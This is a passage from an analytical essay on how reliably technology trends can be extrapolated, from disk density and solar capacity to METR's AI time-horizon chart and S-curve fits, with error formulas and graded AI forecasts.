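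That series is an estimate. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the series includes labour, chemicals and machines, but leaves out quality control and most of the data analysis. The estimate also assumes that the old machines read each stretch of DNA six times on average and the most common new ones thirty times, because the new machines produce shorter fragments. For a laboratory that has to interpret the genome as well as read it, total costs have fallen by less than the chart suggests.

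| Case and measure | Rate before | Bend | Rate after | Main cause | Foreseeable at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller aircraft: speed record | +5.4% a year | 1939 | +0.2% a year | Physical limit | Yes |
| Airliners: cruising speed | +4–5% a year | about 1958 | about zero | Rising cost per step | The fuel cost, yes; the weak market, less so |
| Jet aircraft: official speed record | +6.5% a year | 1965 | +0.5% a year to 1976, then zero | No demand for more | The engine's limit, yes; the lack of demand, hardly |
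| Hard disks: bits per square inch | about +40% a year | about 2010 | about +4% a year to 2021 | Successor late | The limit, yes; the length of the delay, by few |
| Sequencing: cost per genome | halved every 5 months | about 2011 | halved every 2.7 years | One-off gain used up; perhaps weak competition | That it would slow, yes; by how much, unclear |

Engineers were good at identifying the limits of the technology they were using but much worse at predicting when its replacement would work. Whether there would be demand for more speed was not an engineering question. As with chips, a limit on present AI methods need not stop AI progress overall, but anyone who defends the extrapolation by counting on researchers to find a new method is making an assumption that proved wrong for Seagate.

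### Solar power and birth rates

Forecasters have also predicted plateaus that did not come. A well-known example is the yearly *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared successive editions with the solar capacity the world added each year. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports his finding that the agency's solar projections had been too low every year since 2002.

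The IEA's 2018 baseline forecast had yearly solar additions falling to about 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world added almost 135 gigawatts in 2020 (PV Tech, *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*), and the IEA expected it to add nearly 600 in 2025 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025).

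In the IEA's defence, its baseline was a scenario for what would happen if governments kept their current policies, rather than a prediction. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, argues that it made little sense even on those terms. If policy had driven the growth, keeping the policy should have kept the growth going. The scenario also conflicted with the economics of mass production. Every doubling of cumulative production had cut the cost of solar panels by 20% to 25%. Starting from about 500 gigawatts, roughly the world total in 2018, adding 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years would multiply the total by five. Those 2.3 doublings would cut costs by 40% to 50%, and cheaper panels should attract more buyers. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary caps on solar power.

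Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar additions to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. The industry had already passed that level when PV Tech published *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

The IEA's more recent scenarios are nearly flat again. Its 2025 outlook projects average solar additions of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency may be right this time, since solar additions have to level off eventually and it now cites specific slowdowns, including one in China. Its many past misses are a reason to check its model, but they aren't evidence that growth will continue.

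Forecasts of falling birth rates show a similar pattern. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the United Nations repeatedly projected an imminent slowdown in countries where birth rates were declining steadily, but the rates kept falling. The decline has to slow at some point because a birth rate cannot fall below zero, and South Korea's rate rose from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024. The blog notes that rates are still falling in Colombia and Chile.

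### What such lists prove

Astral Codex Ten includes the solar and birth-rate forecasts in a "hall of fame" of forecasts that predicted an S-curve's flattening too early. A critic could easily list errors in the opposite direction, such as Kryder's 40-terabyte drive, the 100-terabyte roadmap and the supersonic airliner. Both lists would be accurate, but they wouldn't show which error is more common.

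People choose these cases after they know the outcome, so the cases don't show how often trends continue. Suppose a forecaster extended 1,000 technology trends by ten years. Whether the line held in 900 cases or only 100, a writer could find five spectacular breaks and five spectacular continuations, and a reader who saw only those ten could not tell which rate was the true one.

Writers also prefer to cite forecasts that missed badly, because a chart of one that missed by 20% is dull and rarely gets shared. The collected cases therefore exaggerate how far forecasts typically miss, whether too high or too low.

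A long run of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems when the forecasts share an assumption, because they are not independent tests. If Koomey is right, the IEA's mistaken projections over nearly two decades largely repeat one modelling assumption. The disk forecasts of 2006, 2009 and 2014 all depended on new recording methods arriving in time.

The cases are more useful for showing what to ask about a particular trend than for estimating the odds that a trend will hold. The IEA's scenarios went wrong because the agency gave too little weight to falling costs, and Seagate's because the company took a difficult invention for granted. Asking about such mistakes can improve a single forecast, but to estimate the odds, researchers need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how their curves turned out.

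## How much error to expect when a trend is extended

Large samples of technologies show how far straight-line forecasts typically miss. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. They included every record they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap and used the same unit throughout. The longest covered 39 years. They didn't select technologies by how their trends ended, although people probably keep longer records of products that succeed.

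The researchers tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to data from before a chosen past year, then compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. This is an out-of-sample test, because the data used to judge each rule played no part in fitting it.

One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

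The two laws performed alike because production itself usually grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls at a rate a per year and cumulative production x grows at a rate g:

cost = c₀ × e^(−at) and x = x₀ × e^(gt).

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law with exponent a/g. If a is 0.10 and g is 0.30, the exponent is one third, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21%.

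So these data are little help in predicting what happens when production stops growing exponentially. Then a Moore-type line continues at the old rate, while a Wright-type line slows when plotted against time. This matters for AI because spending may not keep growing at its recent pace. Checking one law against the other also gives little protection against error, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* found that the two laws' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

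Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error grew from a factor of two after eleven years to more than five after twenty-one. Errors varied far more between technologies than between forecasting formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's past progress was than from choosing the best formula.

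### Deriving the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula. They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, and n is a shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. In an ordinary fitted line, the value returns to the line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk the shock is permanent and later progress starts from the new cost level.

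A forecaster with m past yearly changes estimates the drift by their average. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between have no effect on the estimate. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong in two ways:

1. The estimated drift contains the average of m past shocks, which has variance K²/m. Over τ years the forecaster multiplies that error by τ, and so its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m.
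2. The future brings τ new shocks, each with variance K². Together they contribute K²τ.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

This example uses a measure with a six-year record, such as METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025, and treats it as six yearly changes. It assumes K is 0.3, about the figure for hard disks in Farmer and Lafond's data. The last column gives the factor by which a forecast is off when its error is one standard deviation.

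| Years ahead (τ) | New shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/6) | Sum | Typical miss, K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.4× |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.9× |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2.8× |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 6.0× |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast period is as long as the historical record. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope is the larger source.

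For a quantity that grows quickly, even a large error in level may only slightly shift the date when it reaches a given level. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, an error of a factor of 1.9 is less than one doubling, or about six months. But Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improved faster had larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.92 for a seven-month doubling time, although that rate is faster than any in their data. With this K, the typical error after three years is a factor of seven, or about 20 months.

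The uncertainty in METR's forecast of a one-month time horizon in mid-2029 depends heavily on K. Kwa and colleagues gave the forecast an 80% interval about two years wide. Starting from early 2025, the formula gives an interval of roughly 21 months if K is 0.3 and more than five years if K is 0.92. Their interval is therefore about right if AI progress is as smooth as progress in hard disks was, but much too narrow if it follows the pattern for faster technologies. Six yearly changes are too few to show which is correct. Even if the shocks follow a normal distribution, the true K could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

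### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so the shocks were not independent. Once the model allowed for this, its predicted errors matched the observed ones well.

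The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. Using 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the authors estimate about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The uncorrected formula gives about 1%.

Errors kept falling as the records grew longer, from m = 4 to m = 16, so old data still held useful information about the current rate. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

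The significance test used to choose the 53 technologies covered each one's full record, including years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster halfway through such a record could not have known that the technology would pass. The 13 technologies dropped included nuclear power, whose costs rose, so the results probably understate the error for a technology whose improvement might stop. The results also concern unit cost, which is easier to define than the capability of an AI model.

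Still, this is the best evidence that simple extrapolation deserves some weight. Some trends in the sample broke, but the breaks weren't common or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

### As long again

The random walk has a constant drift, so it can't be used to predict when a trend will change. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed Lindy's law, the "as long again" rule, as a default for trends nobody can explain. Its formula follows from the assumption that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its duration.

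Suppose the trend has lasted t years and will last L years in total. The share of its life already past, t/L, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if t/L is at most t/(t + s), and the probability of that is also t/(t + s). The 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9 = 2/9.

Alexander describes the expected remaining life as an average in one place and a median in another. Under his assumption it is the median, because setting t/(t + s) to one half gives s = t. The mean is infinite because very long lives are too likely for the average to be finite. If the mean were seven more years, the trend would have to be more likely to end soon. In the same family of distributions (the Pareto family), the chance of surviving two years would be (7/9)², and the chance of ending within them would rise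 to 40%.

The starting date matters even more.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 2/11 = 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 2/9 = 22% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 2/4 = 50% |

Alexander himself calls the usual date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. His rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the time horizon began to double faster in 2024, so the 50% applies to the current pace. The 22% is better suited to rapid progress in general. In both cases, a trend "ends" when it changes shape, either by speeding up, as this one did in 2024, or by slowing down.

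The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began studying AI charts because progress had become fast, and nobody knows whether such moments tend to come early or late in a trend. The rule is useful mainly as a guard against extreme confidence that AI progress will stop this year or that it will continue for decades.

### The burden of proof

Alexander draws the stronger conclusion that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level must either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why his default does not apply. A sceptic with a model should have estimated how fast data centres grow and algorithms improve, and should be able to say where existing forecasting models go wrong.

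The opposing view is that a trend should be given no weight until someone explains what causes it. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates this with an imaginary Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. A spokesperson boasts that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money after two years, and dismisses doubts about the fund's finances as elaborate theory. But anyone who understands where the money comes from knows that the payments must stop. Expecting them to continue also relies on a theory, namely that whatever produced the past returns will keep producing them.

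Extrapolated trends can also contradict each other. If a company with revenue of $30 billion grew tenfold every year, its revenue would exceed the size of the world economy within four years, unless the economy also grew at an unprecedented rate. The two trends cannot both continue, and the charts do not show which one will change.

The Ponzi example shows that knowing what causes a trend can be a reason not to extend it, but a trend can still be useful when its cause is unknown. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were informative even though they relied on the record of similar trends and used no information about what drove each technology. Knowing the causes does not guarantee a good forecast. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Waiting for an explanation can also make people slow to recognize progress.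 Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that dismissing language models was still the norm after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though a single success is little evidence of how often extrapolators are right.

Alexander's burden of proof should therefore depend on how strong the claim is. At seven months per doubling, a 16-hour time horizon would take about two years to reach one working month. Someone who says it will never get there is far more confident than the default allows and should explain why, but someone who gives a one-in-five chance that the trend breaks first is applying Alexander's rule. An optimist who is 95% sure that the line will hold for two years needs a model as much as the sceptic who says never.

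### How dated AI forecasts have done

AI has no equivalent of the 6,391 hindcasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the field's main weaknesses include having few forecasts that have come due and few independent checks on influential models. But a few forecasts with specific target dates can now be scored.

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the leading model on its chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled twice over the next fourteen months, to four hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The forecast was too low by a factor of at least four. Even a four-month doubling time would have given only 11 hours.

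By the error formula, a miss of that size is almost four standard deviations if K is 0.3, but only about 1.3 if K is 0.92. This is some evidence that AI progress is less smooth than progress in hard disks, and that METR's interval was too narrow. Critics of extrapolation usually warn about errors in the opposite direction. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? (2026)*, which fitted an S-curve to METR's original data, had considered a plateau plausible.

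Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast in September 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was right if the standard is 50% success, since Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at that rate was at least twice as long. But few employers would consider a 50% success rate on day-long tasks enough to count as doing a full day's work.

At 80% success the forecast probably failed. In the baseline model that Nguyen and Fithian use in their re-analysis of METR's tasks, the logarithm of a model's odds of success falls by the same amount, β, every time the length of the task doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50% success and 4 to 1 at 80%, so the 80% horizon is shorter by

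ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39/β doublings.

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon was roughly five times the 80% horizon, a gap of 2.3 doublings. With the same gap, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about three hours, and an 80% horizon of eight hours requires a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR's figure is a lower bound, so it does not strictly rule out an 80% horizon of eight hours. At four months per doubling, an eight-hour horizon would arrive about nine months later at 80% than at 50%, so a forecast of "a full working day" is incomplete without a success rate.

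AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, developments that the scenario places twelve months apart would be about eighteen months apart.

That average combines very different results. One of the worst was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was made before a METR study found that AI tools slowed developers down. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, says the low score is mostly due to this revised starting point rather than slow growth since, and that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The overall 65% therefore depends on which quantities AI Futures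 Project included and how it weighted them, and it was grading its own work.

It is also unclear how far a detailed scenario should count as a forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. The details were meant to make the story concrete, and each one made the whole scenario less likely. The grade is a fair test of Kokotajlo's timeline at that point, but a less fair test of what all the authors expected.

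Panels of forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters predicted higher AI benchmark scores for 2025 than were achieved, but argues that as a group they should not change their views much as a result. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, though someone who considers benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI could expect rapid benchmark gains and still think it is far off. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

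Expert forecasts of more distant events can't be checked yet, but they have been unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date in a large survey of AI researchers for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. That shift is larger than the gap between the dates METR's faster and slower trends give for month-long tasks.

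Bolder predictions did worse, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades two of them as false. One gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The other was a developer's prediction that his project would produce human-level AI by the end of that year, on which he had offered to bet up to $100,000. Neither extended a measured trend, so they are stronger evidence against confident guesses than against extending straight lines.

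Most of these forecasts cover the same short period, and several depend on the same few models, so they are closer to one test than to half a dozen independent ones. If a single laboratory had released its best model six months later, METR's line would have looked more accurate, and AI 2027's predictions would have looked even further ahead of events.

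## Why an S-curve is hard to recognise before it bends

A forecaster who expects a trend to level off can fit an S-curve to past data instead of a straight line, and estimate the ceiling and the inflection point from the fit. This works well once growth has nearly finished but rarely before the inflection point, when an S-curve differs so little from an exponential that ordinary measurement error hides the difference.

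### The size of the early signal

The formula for the logistic curve is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with the exponential

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀)).

Dividing the first by the second gives

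y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K.

The S-curve therefore falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling. The table shows how the gap grows if the initial doubling time is four months, about the recent pace of METR's time horizon.

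| Share of ceiling reached (= shortfall) | Delay behind the exponential | Current doubling time | Distance from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 4.4 months | 12.7 months before |
| 25% | 1.7 months | 5.3 months | 6.3 months before |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | – |
| 75% | 8 months | 16 months | 6.3 months after |
| 90% | 13.3 months | 40 months | 12.7 months after |

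The S-curve takes about 13 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it. Even then it is only four months behind the exponential, and a laboratory could cause the same delay by postponing one important release by four months.

METR's measurements are far too imprecise to give early warning of a bend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. The lower end is 47% below the estimate, and a logistic curve falls that far below the exponential it first resembles only when it has almost reached its inflection point. The same release added 73 tasks and dropped 15, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that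 Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen.

Averaging over more models reduces the error only slowly. Suppose a forecaster knew the exponential exactly, and each model's horizon had an independent error of up to a factor of two either way, at 95% confidence. Detecting a 25% shortfall would take about six models, and detecting a 10% shortfall would take about 43, all released at that stage of the curve. METR's original data set had only 33 models in total. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same models, and the fitted line tilts towards the latest points, which hides part of the shortfall.

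METR gives the models largely the same tasks, so some of the error cancels when it compares them. But much of the remaining error affects the newest models most, where a bend would appear. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction had a smaller effect on earlier models and tended to raise the horizons of the weakest. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by 40%, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Either adjustment could make a steady trend appear to bend.

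### What early data leave open

Better measurements would not fully solve the problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why by writing growth as a product:

growth per year = k × H(y) × y.

Here k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 at the start to zero at the ceiling. In a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K, where K is the ceiling. Early data show k clearly but contain almost no information about K, because H is close to 1 at that stage whatever the ceiling is. After the inflection point, new data show K clearly but add little information about k.

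A logistic curve bends a little from the start, so perfect measurements would reveal its ceiling. Some other S-curves are purely exponential at first. If H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to fall, even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In one of the paper's simulations, two epidemics with different rates of immunity and incubation have the same case numbers for 18 days, then diverge sharply. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will give a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the choice of formula.

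Ceilings fitted early also tend to be too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the inflection point is at half the ceiling. When they refitted a simulated epidemic as new cases came in, the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date, until the epidemic reached its real inflection point. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

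In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later writers have repeatedly announced that "peak oil" was imminent while production kept rising. Similarly, a July 2020 paper fitted a logistic model to Covid-19 cases and predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Both groups of forecasters had good reason to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite and so is the number of people a virus can infect, but they couldn't infer from this how close the ceiling was.

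Knowledge from outside the data can improve an estimate of the curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues generated 500 sets of five noisy points leading up to the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though any single estimate could be much further off.

The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of trend to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, and all four matched the past results about equally well. Extended forward, the exponential trend reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, an accelerating trend reached it in November 2027, and the trend with a ceiling almost never reached it. A commenter objected that only the exponential and a slightly accelerating curve would fit METR's older models too. With those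 models added, the four fits still scored almost the same, although none of the smooth curves followed the change of pace in 2024 well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* instead judges candidate curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them.

### The S-curve of June 2025

The best-known attempt to find a bend in METR's chart is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania posted in February 2026. They found that the inflection point of a logistic curve had already passed, whereas Kwa and colleagues had claimed in an appendix to METR's original paper that it would be far in the future.

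The S-curve fit used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's ceiling, growth rate and inflection date were chosen to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the models' horizons. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 and had a mean squared error of 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of METR's values suggests, the typical gap is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

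The paper doesn't discuss the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it from the date of its midpoint. That date falls between the releases of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 that July, which had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's original data. The midpoint is therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes. Fitting the same formula to METR's published horizons gives about the same ceiling.

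The claim that a logistic curve has passed its inflection point is much bolder than it sounds, because it means the quantity can never double again. Ge and colleagues were more cautious in their text, where they called both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. But they also wrote that the data do not support exponential growth, and the fit gives little support for that conclusion.

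### Raw minutes or logarithms

The two errors, 27.4 and 339.9, come from curves fitted by different criteria. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual horizons, while METR minimises the squared gaps between their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10% miss on a 173-minute horizon is 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squares. Predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The few models with the longest horizons therefore determine the curve, and the first five years of data hardly affect it. A rough refit of the S-curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, under a tenth of the actual figure. On a logarithmic scale, that would be one of the worst errors in the set.

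The exponential scored badly because recent models did better than it predicted, which is not a sign of levelling off. A line fitted to the logarithms of METR's 15 horizons runs below the four newest models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by roughly 25 to 50 minutes each. Those four gaps account for nearly all of its score of 339.9, and all of them are within METR's 95% intervals for those models.

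An exponential fits much better when it is fitted to the raw minutes, as the S-curve was. By a rough calculation, a doubling time of about five and a half months brings its error below 100. Most of the difference between the paper's two error figures therefore comes from the choice of scale. The S-curve still fits better, but it has three parameters instead of two, and with data from only 15 models, the extra parameter makes a close fit much easier.

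Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They say that comparing curves fitted to different targets is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They say they had too few models for an out-of-sample test, and note that METR's study has the same weakness.

The right scale depends on the question. A raw scale gives the most weight to recent models, which may be reasonable for predicting the next model's horizon in minutes. But it is poorly suited to deciding whether growth has been exponential since 2019, because that question is about ratios and concerns the early years as much as the late ones. METR's measurement errors are also closer to a constant percentage than to a constant number of minutes, which is another reason to use a log scale for that question.

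The location of the inflection point also depends on the scale. Suppose a horizon starts at one minute and has a ceiling 14 doublings higher, at about 273 hours. If the horizon itself follows a logistic curve, the inflection point comes at about 137 hours, with one doubling left. If the number of doublings follows the logistic curve, it comes at about two hours, with seven doublings left. The forum post's trend with a ceiling is of the second kind, because its S-curve is on an ability scale that rises roughly with the logarithm of task length. Saying that AI has "passed the inflection point" could therefore mean that the horizon will at most double again or that it will grow more than a hundredfold.

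### Two S-curves multiplied

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has a more interesting argument behind it. It separates what a language model can do without special training in reasoning from what that training adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t)).

Both base(t) and reasoning(t) are logistic curves, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. On this account, base capability grew exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off because further scaling was too expensive. Reasoning, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, kept the total rising. The apparent exponential would then be two successive S-curves, much like the airspeed record when jets replaced propellers.

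Fitting this model to the results on individual tasks put the base curve's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper was posted. The base curve's date is weakly supported. Almost all of the 15 models released after September 2024 had reasoning training, so the data provide little evidence of how base models would have developed on their own.

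The paper supports the idea with a theorem about the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps rising until the last, and from then on stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. This happens because growth rates add when quantities are multiplied. While all k components are growing exponentially, the product's growth rate is k times that of any one of them, and it falls by one component's share each time a component levels off. With two components, the doubling time doubles when the first levels off, and growth stops when the second does.

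The theorem describes growth that slows in stages, but the growth of METR's horizon sped up. According to METR, the horizon on the original tasks doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 109 days from 2024 onwards. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because the 1 in its brackets lets reasoning start from nothing and add new growth. But the theorem omits that 1, so it doesn't cover the fitted model.

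The theorem also assumes that the number of S-curves is fixed, which is what critics of extrapolation most need to show. The product of those curves must then level off, but a further component would postpone the plateau. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the outlook depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives. The data cannot show whether one will, and the paper leaves that question to people who know the field.

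They report that the version with S-curves had a mean squared error of 203.7 on raw horizons, against 2,874.7 for a version in which both components grow exponentially, and take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. A third version used splines, which can take almost any smooth shape, and had an error of 511.8. Splines should be able to come close to imitating an S-curve, so their higher error suggests that these results depend heavily on how each version was fitted. The single S-curve's much lower error, 27.4, also suggests this, since it was the only one of the four fitted directly to minimise that error.

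### What the next models showed

There was already evidence against the single S-curve before the paper appeared. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models, to its chart. Its horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, well above the curve's implied ceiling of about 200 minutes. But the 95% interval went down to 110 minutes, so this result alone could not have shown that the ceiling was wrong.

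The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper came out, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The releases alone could not refute the paper, but METR published the models' time horizons two weeks later. After the correction in March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, about three and a half times the ceiling. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, nearly five times the ceiling.

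METR made these later measurements with its new set of tasks, which generally gives recent models longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage would put it at a little over five hours. When METR adjusted Opus 4.6's horizon for errors in the human task times and left out the public tasks, the lowest result was 5 hours 9 minutes. With both adjustments, someone could still have defended the S-curve in March 2026. Applying the same reduction to Mythos Preview would leave its horizon at about seven hours or more, so this defence would have failed in May.

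Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in its list of S-curves announced too early, ahead of the solar and birth-rate forecasts. The criticism is fair for the single S-curve, but the blog tests only that curve. The curve's inflection date was eight months before publication, and its ceiling was about twice the horizon at the inflection. Sandberg and colleagues had warned about this pattern.

The second model is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then began to level off. No AI model released in the first half of the year could show which of the two was right. Both forecasts were far too low, with a time horizon of about four hours in May 2026, compared with 16 or more for Mythos Preview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative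 a month later.

Still, the same miss is a bigger problem for the S-curve. Someone who believes in exponential growth can respond by shortening the doubling time, and METR's later data had already suggested about four months. The second model limits how high the horizon can go. If its horizon was between four and five hours when reasoning reached its inflection point in June 2026, its ceiling was probably around ten hours, because the reasoning term can at most double after that and the base term had little growth left. Mythos Preview was above that level before the slowdown was due to begin. Ge and colleagues could refit the model with a higher ceiling and a later date, but that would be a new forecast.

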